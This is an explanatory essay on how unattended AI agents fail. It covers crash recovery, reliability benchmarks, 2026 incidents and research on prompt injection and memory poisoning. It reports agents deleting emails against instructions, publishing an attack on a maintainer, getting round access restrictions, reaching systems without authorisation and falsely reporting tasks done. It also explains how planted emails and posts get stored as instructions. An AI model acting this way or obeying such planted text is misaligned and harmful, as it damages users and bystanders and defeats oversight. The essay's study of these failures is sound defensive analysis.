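Some actions cannot be fully undone. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) gives three examples: an agent can easily close a GitHub issue it has opened, can only partly take back a discount, and cannot unsend a message to a customer. Other actions can be undone only for a time. The assistant can reverse a declined invitation until the event takes place, and a wrong calendar entry until someone books a flight around it. If an agent has persistent memory, undoing an error properly requires correcting the bad note in memory and repairing whatever the agent did because of it. Ding and colleagues call this kind of rollback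 the rarest capability in the literature they surveyed.

An average error rate also doesn't show how much harm each error does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Six misfiled receipts and six wrong bank transfers would give the assistant the same 1% error rate.

### What breaks in unattended software

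People who use ordinary software help it recover from errors. They notice that a page has frozen, check whether a payment went through and decide whether to press the button again. An unattended agent needs other software to do these jobs.

One common error is a crash halfway through a task. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) explains a remedy in which the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the recorded steps and rebuilds its state from their results. It can still repeat an action if it crashes after acting but before recording the result. In a purchase described in *agents that act rhythmic*, the agent's process crashes after the shop has placed a hold on the user's card, and restarting could charge the user twice for one order.

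The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request. If the same key arrives again, the receiving service returns its first answer instead of repeating the action. tianpan.co's *Why Long-Running AI Agents Break in Production* (2025) recommends such a key for every change an agent makes outside its own system. The developer should derive the key from the original event rather than the text of the request, because a model may word its second attempt differently. The payment company Stripe keeps keys for only 24 hours, so an agent that tries again after a weekend should first check whether the original payment went through, or it could pay twice.

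An event inbox cannot help when a notice never arrives. A daily sweep can catch these lost events by comparing the mailbox itself with the list of handled events and adding whatever is missing.

Two workers can end up running the same task even if the developer allows only one. The supervising software may decide that a slow worker has crashed and start a replacement, and then the old worker resumes. Restate's *why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* lists lost updates, duplicate actions and confused agents among the results. Restate, which sells software for this problem, recommends numbering the attempts and rejecting writes from older ones. This keeps the agent's records consistent, but it can't take back an email that the old worker has already sent.

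An agent can also act on information that has gone out of date since it read it. Prakash gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and another three weeks for the goods, and the supplier may change the price in the meantime. Similarly, the assistant might find three o'clock free on Thursday, wait overnight for the user's approval, and then book a dentist appointment over a meeting that the user accepted at breakfast. The agent should check the calendar again just before it books, and the calendar software should reject the booking if the slot is no longer free. Approvals should also expire. The agent's notes can go out of date too, over a longer period. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's memory search ranks it higher.

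Instructions can disappear when a transcript exceeds the model's input limit and the software replaces the older part with a summary. If the user wrote "never email the landlord without asking me" on Monday, and Thursday's summary covers only the state of the rent dispute, the agent will email the landlord without any sign that the rule existed. Ding and colleagues add that a summary can lose the exact date or reference number that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. Developers can keep standing instructions in a separate file and insert them word for word at the start of every run. If breaking a rule would do serious harm, restricting the agent's permissions is safer than relying on a written instruction.

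Loops waste money and can annoy other people. The assistant may answer an automatic reply, receive another and answer that too. It may also retry a failed task on every run because the task stays on its list. An agent that retries once a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour night. Doubling the wait after each failure cuts that to 9. Developers can also set limits on money, steps and time that the model cannot change, and have the agent ignore events it caused. Cloos and colleagues' software automatically told their agents to continue whenever they stopped. Some agents answered several of these prompts in a row with just a full stop, and each reply used another model call without doing any work.

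The last problem is that when an agent reports only what needs attention, its user can't tell whether silence means that all is well or that the agent has stopped running. An expired login is worse, because the agent may keep running and find no new mail. It could then conclude that nothing needs attention, much as the security agents treated an empty search as good news. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarises the experience of the company Every, which ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. The agents needed constant monitoring, manual repairs after crashes and frequent new logins, and Every eventually moved to Anthropic's hosting service.

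The remedy is for the agent's software to contact a monitor on another machine after each run, and for the monitor to alert the user if it hears nothing for, say, two hours. Kiberon Labs' *Durable Agent* points out that a log of each step helps to tell a slow agent from one that has stopped. But contacting the monitor shows only that the program ran. A message such as "read 31 emails, the latest from 6:52" also shows that the agent can still read the mailbox. A developer can also send a daily test email that the agent has to report.

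### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Most benchmarks measure capability, the average share of tasks that a model completes. Reliability also covers whether it completes the same task every time, whether it can predict its own failures and how bad those failures are. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Over five attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. An agent that does the same job every morning needs to succeed every time.

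*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

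The models were weakest on consistency and often failed at tasks they had already solved, even though the researchers had turned off the adjustable randomness where the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The amount of computing also varied widely between attempts at the same task, so an agent's usual bill is a poor guide to how much a single night could cost at worst.

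The models handled failing tools well, but many were more sensitive to changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An email assistant with this weakness could consistently misread one correspondent's requests because of how that person phrases them.

Newer models improved in two ways that matter when nobody is watching. Their average stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, and they broke the rules of a task much less often. Still, Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* cites figures from the study's appendix that put violations of medium or high severity at 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. On GAIA, some of the most recent models had also become worse at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, a distinction an agent needs when it decides whether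 to ask.

These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models in the study also predate those of autumn 2026, so the results don't establish how reliable Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is. Still, a trend this flat over two years makes it unlikely that reliability simply follows from capability.

### How much shorter are the tasks an agent can do reliably?

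METR's time horizon also shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them reliably. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a figure for 99%, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending a standard curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length) through GPT-5's two figures gives about half a minute. That is far outside the range METR measured, so it is only a rough indication of how much stricter 99% is than 50%.

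Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, newer models make fewer errors on tasks of any fixed length, including short routine actions. But the ratio between the length of task a model can do half the time and the length it can do reliably has hardly changed, so users who hand over longer tasks as soon as a model can sometimes do them will see as many failures as before.

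METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but they were weaker on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Much of an always-on assistant's work also requires judgment, since no program can check, for example, whether it should have declined an invitation.

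OpenAI has reported similar results for its own agents. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. The checks on training runs are the closest of these to an always-on agent's work, because the agent watches a process and has to notice when something goes wrong.

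*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. His ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes for Google's. Part of the difference may arise because some real tasks may be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but some will appear in a user's inbox.

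Whole jobs are harder still. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% for the best model in October 2025 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

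### Agents that run for days or months

Long trials are fewer, and most involve a person at some point. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. If an agent misreads an instruction in the first hour of such a project, all its later work can be wrong, as can happen with a wrong standing instruction.

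Cloos and colleagues' 30-hour runs, which had no human intervention, show how far identical agents can diverge. All 13 started with the same files on the same island. Twelve recorded a way to combine a jump with a move, which let them reach the raised platforms. The other agent never recorded the technique or reached a platform, and it spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. This was not a failure, because nobody had assigned it a task. But a user with a single assistant has no others to compare it with and might never learn what it had missed.

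Holloran's agents have worked on his repositories for five months, much longer than either of these tests, but he reviews each change, so he can catch a coding error before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became so widely used despite imperfect reliability because people review their work in this way. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

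## What has gone wrong in practice?

Benchmarks measure how often an agent fails at a set task, but they show little about what happens when an agent with access to real accounts fails. Some cases from 2026 help show this. Two involve people who ran OpenClaw agents for their own purposes, and the others come from a university experiment and from tests of new models. The user's absence explains some of these failures much better than others.

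### The emails an agent deleted while its owner watched

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first had OpenClaw manage a test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent did well there for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. She then let it work on her main inbox and told it to check with her before acting.

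The agent began deleting emails without asking. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces Yue's post about the episode, published on X on 23 February 2026. She could see the deletions from her phone but could not stop them, so she ran to her computer. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised not to do it again. Such a promise has an effect only if the software stores it and the model later follows it, and the agent had just failed to follow a similar instruction.

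Yue suggested that her main inbox was too large. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her emails filled the model's input limit, and the software compressed the earlier transcript to make room. This apparently removed the instruction to ask first. If the test inbox was too small to trigger this compression, even months of good results there could not have revealed the fault.

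This is Yue's best explanation, but she was not sure of it. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed something and had not yet figured that part out.

Accounts of the damage also differ. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at Mobile World Congress that it had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page more cautiously describes an agent that "reportedly tried to delete" her emails despite commands to stop. How much a user can recover depends on the type of deletion. Mail services usually keep emails in the trash for some weeks, but an agent may also be able to erase them permanently.

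Yue noticed her agent's mistake while it was happening, so the agent was not strictly unattended. The detection delay was close to zero, but she still needed time to reach the computer. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its user needs two minutes to stop it after noticing, it will delete 240 emails in that time. If Yue had been asleep, her agent might have continued until it ran out of emails, but we cannot confirm that from this case.

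### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed the agent's submission of a small performance improvement, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

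Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the code because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to spare its volunteer maintainers extra work. He had also written up the problem as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than fixing it would have. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.

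The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of their account on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with.

The operator had told the agent to schedule jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions, submitting code and responding to issues. It also had instructions to blog often so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. One of the scheduled checks probably alerted the agent to Shambaugh's decision.

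The agent sometimes told its operator about comments on its work. The operator wrote that they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". As a result, the agent handled events on its own that it would otherwise have raised with the operator. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it went out.

Shambaugh learned of the post quickly because the agent linked to it in the discussion of its code. But the agent kept running for six days after publication, and the operator did not explain why. Detecting an error quickly is of little use when the person who finds it cannot control the agent or identify the person who can.

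The agent's instructions may also have changed without its operator noticing. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's personality in a file that the agent can edit, and the default version includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve." Rathbun's instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a statement quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines. They suspected the changes began after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A bad line in this file could cause systematic errors because it can affect every later reply. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

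Anyone with access to the blog could delete the post, but that would not undo its effects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with false quotations from Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

It is unclear whether the agent thought of the attack unprompted. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh considered it entirely possible that a person had requested the post or had told the agent to retaliate when crossed. The operator's denial makes this less likely, but the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh argued that it made little difference, because the agent was willing to publish the attack either way. But it matters for oversight, because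 having the operator review posts before publication would only stop attacks that the operator didn't want.

### Unintended actions in Anthropic's tests

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its own models. The cases come from testing and from work inside the company, and none involves a consumer always-on product such as Claude Duet.

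Anthropic sorted the behaviour into four groups. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

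Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", the company's term for Claude getting around a restriction that blocks its task and carrying on. This tendency is especially awkward in an unattended run, because a blocked agent has no user to ask for help and often has to leave the task unfinished and report why.

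The best-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

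Anthropic had asked the model to find and carry out a task on a live page, without knowing in advance which page. No one had asked for a tip about a murder. A heartbeat that prompts an agent to look for work creates a milder version of the same risk, as in Liu and Gabriel's test.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported their complaint that they had not heard about it for months. In such a case, an outsider's wait includes both the time the company takes to discover the action and the time it then takes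 to tell anyone.

The spam label kept the harm small because the police could discard the tip before any detective read it. If it had reached an investigator, nobody could have recovered the hours spent on it or undone the distress to a family who heard of a new lead. Anthropic's safeguards had little to do with this outcome, since the label was already there when the police looked.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company also told the Associated Press that it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access is more dependable because it works whatever the model does. An email assistant cannot be cut off completely, because it needs outside access to be useful.

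The tip is weak evidence about how consumer assistants behave, because in this test a small model chose its own tasks on pages unrelated to any user's needs. Users of consumer assistants give them goals and connect particular accounts, and some products check with the user before acting.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

The most detailed public record of OpenClaw agents under pressure comes from a February experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

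Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the set-up included email accounts and chat servers that the agents shared with their owners and other people. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. A hobbyist might give an assistant this much freedom, though few companies would.

The most instructive failure began when a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and it raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

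Ash had deleted only the local set-up, so the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. He had to reinstall the set-up by hand. The next day, he asked Ash to summarise its day and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook that revealed that the secret existed.

Ash asked before taking a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked someone who had no authority over the account. The failure depended on the owner being absent from the conversation, since he would probably have refused.

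The same was true of several leaks. Another researcher, who also was not Ash's owner, got it to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so, revealing the number along with bank account and medical details. The personal details were invented, so nobody was harmed, but a real leak of this kind could not be undone.

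Shapira and colleagues also found several cases of agents reporting that they had finished a task when the system's state contradicted the report. For example, Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, and an owner who read only Ash's messages would have believed that the email no longer existed. Such false reports are particularly harmful to an absent user, who may have no other source of information.

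Yet the experiment provides little evidence about agents that start their own work. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run, and someone had to notice and restart them. The researchers partly fixed this by upgrading OpenClaw on 10 February, but the agents still did not use these tools to pursue goals over time without explicit instructions. They tended to ask their owners for detailed directions, even when told to act autonomously.

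This is consistent with the leaks, because an agent can ask its owner too often about ordinary work and too rarely about a stranger's request. Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it would also recognise when a situation exceeded its competence and hand over to a person.

The researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often it occurs. Twenty people trying to break a system will find more faults than its owner would in two weeks of ordinary use. The researchers also describe attempts that did not work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

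### Would a present user have prevented these failures?

The cases differ in who noticed the problem and in how much anyone could repair.

| Case | What started the action | Who noticed, and when | What someone could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Work on a large inbox | Yue, during the deletions | Deletions of emails still in the trash |
| Matplotlib | A rejected code change | Shambaugh, soon after publication | The post, but not its effect on readers |
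| Philadelphia tip | A test in which the model invented tasks | The police, when Anthropic told them after 81 days | The tip, which no detective had read |
| Ash's email reset | A stranger's repeated requests | The owner, after the reset | The email set-up, by hand |
| Jarvis's leak | A stranger's request | The researchers who staged it | Nothing, had the details been real |

A user who checked each action before it took effect could easily have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the form itself made the mistake obvious. The same check could easily have stopped Ash's reset and, if the operator is telling the truth, the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent's next step looked wrong to anyone who knew what the owner wanted.

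Yue, by contrast, was watching and still could not prevent the damage. A user at the computer might have limited the deletions to a handful, but would not have stopped the software from dropping the instruction. Watching an agent helps only if the user can also stop it quickly.

A user who was watching might still have missed the remaining faults. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day could let Jarvis forward an ordinary-looking email without noticing the social security number halfway down. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read every message and still overlooked a new line in the personality file.

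An agent and the person supervising it can make the same mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A supervisor who trusted the same description would have had little reason to intervene, because Claude appeared to be attacking a simulated target, as the test required.

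Having the user present helps most when the agent's action itself looks wrong. It helps less when the action looks normal and the fault is in a setting, a summary or a file the user isn't looking at, and these faults are also the most likely to cause systematic errors.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The cases described here don't show how often always-on agents fail. Reporters and incident databases collect failures, and there is no public count of the runs that went without incident.

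Always-on agents could have completed a very large number of runs. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. If, for illustration, 1% of them (26,000) ran OpenClaw's default heartbeat around the clock, they would have completed about 35 million runs in February. Two famous incidents in that many runs would suggest a tiny failure rate only if all failures had become public. If the public heard about one serious failure in 10,000, those two incidents would imply 20,000 serious failures.

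Even when someone has counted the runs, the rate depends heavily on which runs they include. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After the four cases with the faulty simulation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which the model could not cause this kind of harm. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an email assistant would cause such harm.

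The number of failures found also depends on how the transcripts are searched. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Those contained the fourth incident, which dated from January but was not discovered until August. For the larger search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The results were limited to cases at least as severe as the known ones. A lower threshold would presumably give a higher count, since Anthropic's October report describes actions that the company considered less serious.

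Failures are more likely to be publicised when they are easy to see. Shambaugh found the attack because the agent sent him the link, and Yue saw her emails disappear. If an assistant wrongly ignores an invitation, its user may have no way to notice, and a user who does notice has little reason to tell the press. Public cases may therefore make dramatic failures seem more common than they are and leave out most of the quiet ones.

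## How can outsiders steer an agent through what it reads?

The strangers who misled Ash and Jarvis had to talk to them, but a single email is enough if an agent monitors an inbox. The email triggers the agent and adds the sender's words to the model's input. The user doesn't have to open it, click a link or be awake.

The same is true of anything else the agent monitors. A stranger can send a calendar invitation, open an issue in a public code repository or post in a forum. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rates nearly all of these channels as easy for an attacker to use. An email or invitation must be sent to a particular person, who may notice it, but a post on a social network can reach every agent that reads the feed, and few users check the whole feed themselves.

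The sender also chooses roughly when the agent reads the message. With an event trigger, the agent may start reading within seconds, and with OpenClaw's default heartbeat, it starts within half an hour. An attacker who has received an out-of-office reply knows when nobody is likely to be watching, and so has some control over how long the attack goes undetected.

### How an email becomes an instruction

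Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that it wrongly obeys as an instruction. Suppose a gardening newsletter contains a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to start its next summary with a picture of a tulip. If the user's next morning summary starts with a tulip, the injection has worked. The newsletter's author didn't need a password or access to the user's computer.

This can happen because the model receives the user's standing instructions, the agent's notes and the newsletter as one long text. The software marks where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, and sometimes it fails to. Attackers can also imitate the markers, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to these agents. The model may then mistake part of an email for a message from the user.

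An agent told to ignore every request in an email would miss the ones its user wants handled, such as the dentist's. The agent has to judge whether the sender is entitled to what they ask for. A dentist's office may propose a new time for its own appointment, but only the user should decide how the agent writes its summaries.

A harmful injection works in the same way as the tulip. In an example from Anthropic, an email contains a hidden request for the last month of internal messages, and an agent summarising the inbox forwards them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners. The user in this example has at least asked for a summary, but an always-on agent would read the email without being asked. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak,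 that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

### From one message to a later session

If the agent stores what it has read, a message can affect its behaviour long after the run that processed it. Zhang and colleagues divide this process into three stages: exposure, memory and behaviour. They imagine an email that appears to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads it during a heartbeat and saves the recommendation. Days later, the user asks the agent to install the software, and it picks that version. The user never saw the email, which contained no instruction to the agent.

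If the agent had searched for a version when the user asked, it would probably have cited a source that the user could check. A note in memory may no longer include its source, so advice based on it looks like the agent's own knowledge.

In OpenClaw and similar programs, the two files that matter most are the memory file, MEMORY.md, and the heartbeat file, HEARTBEAT.md. The software loads MEMORY.md at the start of each session, so a false note there can affect any later conversation on the same subject. A malicious line in HEARTBEAT.md can take effect without the user saying anything.

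### How often did false posts change later answers?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether false information alone could steer agents through what they read. They ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different personality, and built a private copy of Moltbook for them to read. Heartbeats ran in the user's main session, as they do by default. They planted nine false posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited papers that don't exist.

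The false post misled the agents 47% of the time on average when a forum moderator had written it, every comment agreed with it, and the user asked a related question in the same session. The agent with a bold personality was misled most often, at 61%, and the sceptical one least often, at 17%. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker can fake that agreement with a few extra accounts. Letting the agents search the web reduced the average only to 44%, because they could choose not to search or trust the post anyway.

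The researchers then tested whether the false content would survive into a new session. Before the first session ended, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in words that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request. The agent had read either the false post alone or, more realistically, a feed in which 1 of 20 posts was false. The table gives the results for tests without web search.

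| User's request before the session ended | Saved, false post alone | Misled later, false post alone | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Note anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

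With the most explicit request, the false post misled the agents 47% of the time in the session when they read it and 76% of the time after they had stored it. This fits the idea that a claim becomes more convincing once it is separated from its source. Web search helped more after storage, reducing the rate from 76% to 42%.

The realistic feed gives the better estimate of the risk, and its figures are much lower. In this experiment, the agents saved false information only when the user asked them to save something. But OpenClaw can also save notes by itself before it compresses a long transcript, and Zhang and colleagues mention a variant, CoPaw, that writes to memory more readily.

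The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each result, so small differences may be due to chance. The test used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw and one small model, which also judged whether answers were misled. In February, the project's developers received a proposal to remove from the transcript any heartbeats that found nothing. That would shrink the short-term route, but the heartbeat would still share a session with the user.

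### Instructions that outlast the attacker

An attacker can also try to get the agent to store an instruction. Xu, Wang and colleagues call this a carryover attack in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), and they published a benchmark for it in October. In their setup, the attacker can place text once, in an email, web page, document or tool output, and does nothing after that. The attacker cannot change the agent's software or access its files, so the attack works only if the agent saves the instruction itself.

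The benchmark has 101 attacks in 12 everyday settings, such as email, banking and travel booking. Of these, 35 aim to trigger an immediate action, 30 target the heartbeat file and 36 target the memory file. The agents ran on Nanobot, a small open-source program similar to OpenClaw, and used imitation tools, so no real money or data moved. After each attempt to plant an instruction, the researchers ran five more rounds, each in a fresh session. In these rounds, they sent only the standard wake-up message to test the heartbeat file, and an ordinary user request on a related subject to test the memory file.

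| Model | Immediate attack worked | Wrote to heartbeat file | Acted on it in round 5 | Wrote to memory file | Acted on it in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 34% | 40% | 33% | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 60% | 50% | 47% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 93% | 70% | 67% | 42% |

Each figure is a share of the attacks of that type. For most models, the attacker's main obstacle was getting the agent to write the instruction down. Once the instruction was in the heartbeat file, every model acted on more than 80% of the planted tasks at least once. GPT-5.4's result is less informative because it wrote down only one of the 30 tasks.

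The effect didn't fade over the five rounds, which is unsurprising because each session started afresh from the same unchanged file. At OpenClaw's default interval, a planted task that ran on every heartbeat would run 672 times in 14 days. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make the agent repeat an error of the attacker's choosing.

Nanobot's own prompts are part of the problem. They instruct the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation, and to do the same with tasks in the heartbeat file, carrying out each one exactly as written. A model that carried out a planted task was therefore also following instructions from Nanobot's developer.

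GLM-5's behaviour suggests that user confirmation would help. When a note in memory called for sending something to an unfamiliar outside address, the model often asked the user to confirm and skipped the step if no answer came. Doing nothing when a required check or answer is missing is called failing closed, and it meant that only 44% of the instructions in the model's memory file took effect. In the heartbeat runs, however, GLM-5 acted on every planted task at least once, possibly because the wake-up message ruled out asking.

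The memory results are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the user's next request always concerned the planted subject, and most real requests would not. On the other hand, the scoring software looked for particular addresses and could miss an attack that had worked in a slightly different form. The five models are also older than those of autumn 2026.

### Attacks that need no obedience

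An attacker can also do harm even if the model refuses every instruction. Suppose someone sends the hypothetical assistant 2,000 junk emails overnight, ten times the number of events it usually receives in a day. If one worker handles them in turn and each takes 30 seconds, the queue lasts almost 17 hours, and the dentist's email may be at the end. At an invented price of 5 cents a run, processing the junk costs $100. The filter from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 5% of unimportant events, would produce 100 false alerts, and the user could easily miss a real one among them.

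Long messages cause a different problem when every heartbeat resends the main session's history. A 40,000-word attachment would add almost two million words a day to what the agent reads, until the software compressed the transcript. A stranger who sends enough text, even text containing no commands, might also trigger the kind of compression that apparently removed Yue's instruction.

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, describes how an attacker can quietly run up an OpenClaw agent's usage, and therefore its costs, through chains of tool calls.

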